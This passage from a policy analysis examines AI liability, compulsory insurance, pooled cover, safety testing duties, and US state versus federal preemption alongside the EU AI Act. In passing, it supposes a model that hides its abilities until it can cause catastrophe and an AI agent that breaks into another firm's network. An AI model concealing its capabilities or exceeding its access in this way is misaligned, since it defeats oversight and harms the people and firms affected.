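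That calculation assumes strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence often gives a judgment-proof company a better incentive, because taking a precaution may free it from liability. If a court would consider the company careful once it had taken the $20 million precaution, the company would save the full 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million, in expected liability. That is still less than the precaution costs, but the amount the company must have at stake to justify it falls from $40 billion to $20 billion. However, victims would get nothing if the disaster happened anyway.

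Some developers now have more than $40 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. On these figures, it would take the precaution under either rule. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so injured people might have to compete with suppliers for the money. The full $131 billion would cover only 13 percent of the harm in a $1 trillion disaster.

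Smaller companies reach the limit much sooner, as Character.AI's bankruptcy sale showed. But a company's cash can understate what it has to lose, because bankruptcy would also cost its owners their expected future profits, which may be worth far more.

### When regulation works better than liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Applied to AI, these conditions favor different tools for everyday harms and for catastrophes.

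| Condition | Liability works better when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risks better than the government does | Developers know their own models best, but governments may know more about who would misuse them |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for the harm they cause | Large developers can pay for most accidents, but not for the worst catastrophes |
| Chance of being sued | Victims can identify who harmed them and have a reason to sue | Small losses rarely justify a lawsuit, and a model's part in an attack may be impossible to trace |
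| Administrative cost | Supervising everyone would cost more than hearing the few cases that arise | Supervising a handful of frontier developers is cheap, but supervising every deployer is not |

A low chance of being sued weakens a company's incentive to take precautions, just as a lack of money to pay damages does. If a company expects victims to sue over only one in five of the harms it causes, it treats a precaution that prevents $50 million of harm as worth only $10 million.

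Liability looks like the better tool for harms such as a chatbot's bad financial advice or a deleted archive, because the developer or deployer can usually pay and no regulator could check every use in advance. The case for regulation is much stronger for an engineered pandemic, because nobody could pay for the harm and investigators might never establish which model had helped. The regulator still has limited knowledge for choosing precautions, since it did not build the technology. Disclosure duties help by giving it some of what the developer knows.

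Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using liability and safety regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and some companies escape paying for the harm they cause. Suppose a regulator can't tell dangerous coding assistants from harmless ones, so it requires every company to take basic care, which costs $10 million. A company with few assets, which might otherwise have taken no care, now has to spend that amount. A rich company with a dangerous product still has a reason to take thorough care, because it could lose a lawsuit if it stopped at the legal minimum.

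Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors described tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on people outside the company. This is a good argument for harms that a developer can pay for, but for larger harms it depends on finding a way around the judgment-proof problem.

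### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that when AI causes a smaller accident, courts also charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe too large for it to pay for afterwards. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

Take the company with $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. It could not pay for $90 billion of that harm, which amounts to $90 million in expectation. Suppose its model also has a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss, such as an attack on a hospital network that causes $50 million of damage before anyone stops it. To collect the missing $90 million through near misses, a court would have to set punitive damages at:

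$90 million ÷ 0.01 = $9 billion

The company could pay that. If the $20 million precaution halves the chance of both events, it now saves the company about $50 million on average, nearly all of it because the near miss is less likely.

The scheme works badly when near misses are rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $900 billion. Weil accepts that the threat of such damages would not be enough to deter disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by a smaller incident. A model that hid its abilities until it could do enormous damage could cause such a disaster.

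Developers might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. A $20 million filter that halved the risk to hospital networks but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged would save the company about $45 million in expected payments while preventing only $250,000 of expected damage. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would tie the damages to how closely the smaller harm is related to the catastrophic risk. That adjustment is right in theory, but a court would need to know how each safeguard affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

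Setting the award would also require knowing the probability of the disaster. Current tests can't distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance, but the correct award would be $900 million in the first case and $90 billion in the second.

American constitutional law is a further obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $9 billion for $50 million of damage is 180 times the compensation. The Court did not set an absolute maximum, but judges would have to make a very large exception to allow an award of that size.

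### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance that would cover more of the harm. Weil's wider plan, the subject of a talk at Harvard in February 2026, combines strict liability and near-miss damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the company with $10 billion has to buy another $30 billion of cover. The precaution would then reduce the insurer's expected payout by 0.0005 × $30 billion, or $15 million, so the insurer could lower the premium by up to that amount. A full reduction, plus the $5 million drop in the company's own expected losses, would equal the precaution's $20 million cost, and slightly more cover would make the precaution worthwhile.

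The insurer will offer this discount only if it can tell that the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise the company gains nothing by being careful. Insurance can even make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers try to limit it by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover the worst risks.

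*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but critics such as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have documented cases where insurers underpriced policies to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout expects insurance to do little more to prevent ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish companies whose products fail. It has more potential to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where competition gives developers little reason to be careful and young companies tend to be overconfident.

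Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual owned by the developers it covers. A developer could not use only a captive, an insurer that it owns itself, because the risk would stay within the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the market, although the company did not fund the research. Most insurers would gain more from a rule that made everyone buy ordinary cover than from a single mutual, which makes the proposal less self-serving than it might look.

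### Pooled cover and a cap on liability

The United States has used pooled cover for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further harm.

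A similar pool could change AI developers' incentives even if no single company could pay more than before. Suppose six developers each promise to pay up to $10 billion after a disaster caused by any of them. The company considering the $20 million precaution would still reduce its own expected payments by only $5 million. But the precaution would reduce the pool's expected payments by 0.0005 × $60 billion, or $30 million, so the other five would have a reason to insist on it. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an institute they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

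AI developers would probably find this harder. Power companies often serve different regions, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show one another their unreleased models. An inspector who worked for the pool rather than for any one member could reduce that problem.

The pool's incentives also depend on the level of the cap. If the law limited the pool's liability to $30 billion, the precaution would save its members only $15 million, so they would have no financial reason to require it. Critics of nuclear caps also call them a subsidy, because the public bears the harm above the limit. With AI, a cap might still be worth accepting to get a pool that could pay much more than any one developer, but a cap without a pool would just give a rich developer less reason to be careful.

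### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

Insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code. Nearly every chatbot would fit that definition.

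Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. By July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more insurers apply to state regulators for permission to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Fenwick explains that older policies often covered AI without mentioning it, for example as a software error. Insurers are now expressly covering AI or, more often, excluding it.

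Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that wants to help insurers price AI risks, says insurers are adding exclusions faster than new cover (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Most businesses have not bought a separate AI policy, so many have lost protection without noticing. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the government should help build a market for AI insurance because insurance can encourage companies to adopt AI.

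When insurers exclude AI accidents from their cover, a large deployer has to pay for those accidents itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent them. The incentives of a small firm with few assets change less, because a serious accident may bankrupt it with or without the exclusion, but its victims lose the insurer's money.

Developers face a shortage of insurance for the largest risks. In its October 2026 stock market filing, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Developers therefore probably could not comply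 with a law that immediately required $30 billion of catastrophe cover. Lawmakers could start with a smaller amount and raise it as insurers gained experience, or have developers form an insurance pool themselves.

### Evidence from other industries

There is little direct evidence on whether liability makes AI companies more careful or mainly stops them from making products, but there is some from other industries.

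#### Medical implants

Around 1990, American suppliers of the plastics and silicone used in medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. One cause was the failure of jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company that then went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. The implant market was too small to justify such large legal costs, so several suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

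Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this shock to measure how liability affects invention. They compared changes in patenting for implants with changes for other medical devices, which should have shared most trends with implants but did not have the same supplier problem. Patenting for implants fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. The suppliers' patenting of new polymers did not change significantly.

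The same thing could happen with AI. If a small company builds a medical chatbot and can't pay for the harm it causes, patients may sue the developer of the underlying model. The developer could respond by forbidding medical use, which would mostly hurt innovation by companies that build medical products. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, while selling access to models is most of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They could easily leave one risky market, but it would be much harder for them to stop supplying deployers altogether.

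Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protected implant suppliers from most of these suits if their materials met the manufacturer's specifications. That left the manufacturer liable, which helps patients only if the manufacturer can pay. The study does not measure safety, so it can't show how many of the missing implants would have helped or hurt patients.

Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined data on lawsuits against leading medical device firms with data on new products. After lawsuits began in a product category, firms became less likely to introduce products in it, even if they had not been sued. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not patent less. This suggests that ordinary litigation has a more limited effect than the implant crisis did. However, the lawsuits may not have caused all of the decline, because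 firms that were about to launch fewer products may also have had more troubled products to begin with.

Liability can also encourage invention. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more product research, except where those costs were very high. One explanation is that companies invest in safer products until the legal risk is so large that they drop the product.

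#### Cars and oil wells

The evidence about care is better for driving. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as they changed their rules. Traffic deaths rose when states limited drivers' liability for accidents and when a larger share of drivers had insurance. Liability seemed to make people drive more carefully, but compulsory insurance removed some of that benefit.

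Compulsory cover had more encouraging results in Texas oil and gas. Small producers could pollute a site or abandon a well and escape the cost through bankruptcy. In the early 2000s the state strengthened its requirement for producers to obtain bonds, which work much like insurance for the state. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that small producers then caused less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production. The result closely fits the judgment-proof model, since the riskiest producers had been those with the fewest assets to lose.

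Accidents caused by drivers and oil producers are common enough that insurers can price them from past data, and neither group can cause harm on the scale of the worst AI scenarios. The evidence therefore supports compulsory insurance much more strongly for medium-sized AI harms, such as a breach of a hospital's records, than for catastrophes.

### How safety rules affect lawsuits

A developer's duties to disclose and test can change its chance of losing in court. Its published promises can help a claimant show what reasonable care requires, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues. A claimant could also use one developer's promises against another. If five developers test their models for hacking ability and a sixth does not, a court may well ask the sixth why it didn't test.

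An industry can't fully protect itself from liability by keeping its standards low. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost two barges in a storm that their crews would have learned of with working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise find that every AI developer had tested too little. Still, detailed promises are easier to use in a lawsuit than vague ones, so liability gives companies another reason to promise little, on top of SB 53's penalties.

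Breaking a binding safety rule can be even more costly. In the EU, it can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. In many American states, it can establish carelessness if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The resulting damages may then matter more than a small regulatory fine. It is less clear that an American court would treat a developer's broken promise in its own framework the same way, because the legislature did not write the promise.

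A compliance defence, which would protect a developer from lawsuits if it obeyed every rule, would reward testing. A developer unsure whether to pay for an outside evaluation would have a good reason to do so if passing could protect it from billions of dollars in damages. The developer would also know in advance what the law required.

But the defence could discourage developers from taking more care than the regulator requires. In the coding assistant example, a developer facing full liability chose thorough care. If basic care were enough to defeat any claim, the developer would choose that instead, saving $20 million but raising expected harm by $35 million. The problem would get worse as models improved and the official tests became outdated. Developers would also have a stronger reason to lobby for easy tests.

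In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocked most injury claims based on state safety standards. The Food and Drug Administration had reviewed that device in detail, but no American agency approves frontier models, so a similar defence for AI would rest on much weaker checks. The EU's product liability directive is far stricter. Under it, compliance excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

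A weaker defence would keep more of the benefits. A court could presume that a developer was careful if the developer had passed a recent independent test, but let a claimant rebut this by showing that the developer knew of a danger the test missed. The presumption could expire after six months or a major change to the model, so that developers could not rely on outdated results.

### When a developer would rather not know

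Mandatory disclosure and liability can both discourage a developer from looking for problems. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that mandatory disclosure is better for customers once a company has the information, but that companies learn more about their products' risks when they can stay silent about bad news.

Suppose customers would pay a total of $100 million for a model they know little about. A $5 million test is equally likely to show that the model is safer than expected, raising its value to $120 million, or more dangerous, lowering it to $80 million. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer publishes a good result and hides a bad one. As long as customers assume that most silent developers have not run the test, the developer can still charge about $100 million after a bad result. Its average revenue is about $110 million,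 so the test is worth buying.

If the law makes the developer publish either result, its average revenue is only $100 million, so it does better to skip the test and save the $5 million. The public then learns nothing, and the developer never discovers a danger it might have fixed quietly.

Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 working paper finds that this problem also arises under negligence, but not under strict liability. If the developer has to compensate customers for all harm, customers have no reason to pay less for a dangerous model, so the developer gains nothing by hiding the danger. This advantage of strict liability is smaller for frontier AI, because a developer may be unable to pay for the harm.

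Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A test report can show a jury that the company knew about a danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A company that never ran the test might still lose for failing to investigate, but the claimant would first have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for that danger.

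A testing duty removes much of this problem, because the developer can no longer choose not to look for risks. The EU's Code of Practice does this fairly well, since it names the risks to test for and requires testers to try as hard as a likely attacker would. Under California's SB 53, a developer can avoid embarrassing results by promising fewer tests, so the law does it poorly.

Lawmakers could also stop claimants from treating a required test as an admission that the model was dangerous. American courts already tend to stop claimants from using repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. A similar rule for testing should still let claimants use the results against a developer that found a serious danger and released the model without fixing it.

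## Overlapping laws, compliance costs and developers' responses

A developer that sells one model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU has to satisfy all of their rules. It can follow the strictest rule everywhere, offer different versions in different places, or keep the product out of a market for a few months or for good.

Whether a company takes one approach everywhere or varies it by jurisdiction depends mostly on what a rule makes the company change. Suppose its agent breaks into another firm's network, and California, the EU and New York all count the break-in as an incident. California allows 15 days for the report, the EU's Code of Practice five days, and New York 72 hours. The company would run one investigation, establish the facts within 72 hours and send them to all three authorities. But if one country banned a feature that customers elsewhere liked, removing it worldwide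 would reduce sales, so the company would switch it off only in that country.

### One standard for every market

OpenAI wrote one governance framework for both California and the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe both sides of the dispute over whether developers will go beyond shared documentation and follow European rules worldwide.

On one view, the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, spread beyond Europe because companies had to rebuild their databases and consent systems and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. AI rules, on this view, are easier to apply in Europe alone, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The opposing view is that companies that sign the Code will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising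 a model for each market would cost too much.

Each view seems right about different duties. A developer can easily write a report for EU regulators alone. Securing only the European copy of its model weights would do little good, because a thief could steal the same weights from the American copy. Testing falls in between, since a developer could release a model in the United States first and finish the European tests later.

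### Regional versions and delayed releases

xAI's chatbot Grok is a clear example of a regional version. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with it, X announced that it would block Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images were illegal. This was cheap, because X needed only a filter and a user's location. A rule about how a company trains a model would be much harder to satisfy this way.

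Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Meta launched its Meta AI assistant there in March 2025, nearly a year after pausing the launch when Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. In April 2025, its licence for the Llama 4 models excluded people living in the EU and companies based there, although they could still use products others had built on the models. Apple held back Live Translation for AirPods in the EU that September and released it there in December.

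These delays are weak evidence about the AI Act. Meta's assistant was late because of a data protection dispute, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Companies also have a reason to blame regulation for delays, because doing so puts pressure on regulators. American rules can keep models out of Europe too, as the export controls on Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

A developer can also stay in the EU market but refuse to sign the Code. Meta did this in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright rules in particular. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole document. Meta still has to comply with the Act. It can choose its own methods for doing so, but does not know in advance what the office will accept.

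### How the laws make room for one another

SB 53 lets a developer follow a designated federal incident-reporting system instead of California's. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. A developer that tells the office it will use this option complies with California's incident-reporting rule as long as it meets the federal standard, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. The developer would still have to meet California's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports.

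The three states' laws mostly don't conflict, because New York rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's text and Illinois used nearly the same definitions. A developer can therefore reuse most of one framework in all three states, then add New York's registration statement and Illinois's audit.

CSIS does not think this similarity comes from Europe exporting its rules. It traces the 10^26 threshold in the state laws to a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and finds that many of the same people worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. The similarity may not last, though. A Michigan bill would cover developers based on their spending on computing and let them decide whether to report incidents.

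### The attempts to override state law

Congress can preempt, or displace, state laws by passing a federal one. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November. Congress did not pass it.

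President Trump then acted without Congress through an executive order of December 11, 2025, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law.

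An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, as EPIC points out, but a lawsuit or a threat to funding can still persuade a legislature to change one. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. The suits may not be the only reason, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025.

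| Proposal | State duties it would displace | Federal duties in their place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Nearly all AI-specific rules, for ten years | None | Defeated |
| Executive order of December 2025 | None directly | None | In force |
| Great American AI Act | Rules on model development, for three years | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier transparency, audit and incident rules | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | In committee |
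| Senate draft | State AI laws, scope unclear | Duty of care, power to block releases | No text published |
| "Floor" version of the FRONTIER Act | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | As in the FRONTIER Act | Proposed in November 2026 |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave them in place. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, presented the draft as making the leading state rules national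 standards.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The two representatives' next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has a much clearer target. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets of the bill's preemption clause. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. California would lose its requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and Illinois would also lose its audit requirement. AB 1, which relies on state-assigned evaluators, would clearly be at risk of preemption too.

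States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and laws protecting minors. California could therefore continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, and injured people could still sue for negligence. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three subjects listed for preemption.

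The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary from one member's office.

The federal duties would be stricter than the state ones in several ways. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued. U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a company with over $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years to have a federally licensed organisation assess its precautions at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The sponsors' summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident and does not mention injury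 as a condition, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

In other respects the bill is weaker. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not the company knew they were false, while the federal ban covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in a transparency report. The bill's main duties would also apply to different companies, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Only the federal rules would cover a laboratory with low sales but large computing bills. A company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million of AI spending would fall outside the federal rules and might lose its state duties as well.

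### The arguments over preemption

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and the federal government has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a California state office does not. These are good reasons to have a federal law but weaker reasons to remove the state laws, because the three frontier laws are now so similar that complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one. The patchwork argument would become stronger if Michigan, or California through AB 1, adopted different requirements.

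Opponents worry that Congress would set a low standard and then stop states from setting a higher one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The FRONTIER Act provides some of the best evidence for letting states experiment. Its audit section follows Illinois's SB 315 almost phrase for phrase, including the rule that a developer may restrict note-taking. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Illinois could not have enforced an audit law, and Congress might have had no text to copy.

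A federal floor would keep that process going. Trahan proposed one on November 19, 2026 that would leave more protective state laws in force. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective. SB 53 has the broader ban on false statements, while the FRONTIER Act has the larger fines. A court comparing the two laws rule by rule would keep California's ban, but a court comparing them as a whole might not.

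The bill has three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred it to two committees in July. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. EconoTimes reports that the Democrats who take control that month plan to require independent testing of advanced systems but don't have a specific bill yet. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main disagreement was over who would run the tests.

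A stalemate over a federal law is quite possible. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal minimum that states could exceed would not guarantee that, and President Trump could veto it. Democrats have little reason to pass a bill that stops states from going further. Until the two sides agree, the state laws stay in force.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

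The EU had a single law but was not ready to apply all of it on time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in 2026, changed these dates:

| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
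| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The main reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. A firm selling a CV-screening tool would have had to prove that the tool was accurate and robust enough without an agreed way to measure either.

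That is a reasonable case for waiting, but the delay also affects which systems the Act covers. The Act generally covers a high-risk system sold before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 and stays much the same could therefore avoid most of these duties for years, leaving people it wrongly rejects without those protections for longer than the sixteen-month delay.

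The Omnibus kept the main duties for developers of general-purpose models, including documentation and training-data summaries, as well as testing and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, as planned. The delay therefore mostly helps companies that build or use AI for certain sensitive purposes, and helps OpenAI and Google much less as developers of large models.

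### What compliance costs

The most detailed official estimate covers those high-risk systems. In a *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, Renda and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks the draft AI Act would create, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied those hours by wages. This gave a cost of about €29,000 a year for one high-risk system. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

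Critics used these figures to argue that the Act would crush small firms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, calculated in 2021 that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for its first high-risk system. That is 4 percent of its turnover, or 40 percent of its profit at a 10 percent margin. Some of the study's researchers replied that many firms already have a quality management system and that most AI systems are not high-risk. Both points are fair, but a start-up building its first medical product may well face close to the full cost. The study also predates ChatGPT and the final text of the Act, so its figures are only a rough guide.

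Good estimates for frontier developers are harder to find. As a high estimate, suppose a company employs 50 people on compliance at $600,000 each and spends another $20 million on outside evaluators and computing. The total of $50 million a year would be at most 0.25 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the company put at over $20 billion at the end of 2025. For a company just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws, the same amount would be about 10 percent of revenue.

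Delaying a release can cost a large developer more than the paperwork does. If a new model would raise revenue by 5 percent at a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, each month of delay costs the company about $83 million in revenue. This may be why developers have objected more to rules that could delay a release than to rules that require them to publish a document.

### Fixed costs and small firms

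The GDPR is the best-studied example of how compliance costs affect small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the regulation drove about a third of available apps off the market and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following months.

If complying costs €2,000, a developer will withdraw an app that earns €500 a year but can easily keep one that earns €1 million. Many of the lost apps had few users, so the exits alone may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. That estimate leaves out the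 value of better privacy, and it depends on the model's assumptions much more than the count of exits does.

Large firms can also gain when a rule makes their customers nervous. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology firms they shared data with by about 15 percent when the GDPR took effect. The websites dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and Google's share grew. A hospital worried about AI rules might likewise choose a well-known developer over a new one, even if the new one is exempt.

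The state frontier laws mostly avoid burdening small firms directly, because their fullest duties start at $500 million in revenue. A two-person start-up using someone else's model has no duties under them. Costs jump when a company grows past that threshold, but few companies of that size would turn down sales to save a few million dollars on compliance. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are closer to the GDPR, since they have no revenue test and cover many small firms, though the Act gives those firms some relief, such as simpler technical documentation.

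### Whether clear rules help adoption

Supporters of regulation argue that developers can recover these costs, because people and businesses will use AI more readily if they trust it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70 percent thought AI needed regulation and fewer than half were willing to trust it. But ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users while people were expressing similar views, so survey answers about trust may not predict whether people use AI.

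Evidence about how organizations respond to regulation comes from American health care. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) compared state laws on the networks through which hospitals share patient records. Privacy rules alone could reduce the number of networks. Yet among states that offered incentives to build networks, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working ones. The consent requirement seems to have helped by settling privacy concerns that had held the networks back, but it also needed the incentives.

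AI rules could work the same way for a hospital or bank that wants a supplier's safety claims checked before it buys. The rules would have to be specific enough for the buyer to know what a compliant supplier has done. A hospital would learn very little from a developer's framework that promises safeguards "as appropriate", however much it cost to write.
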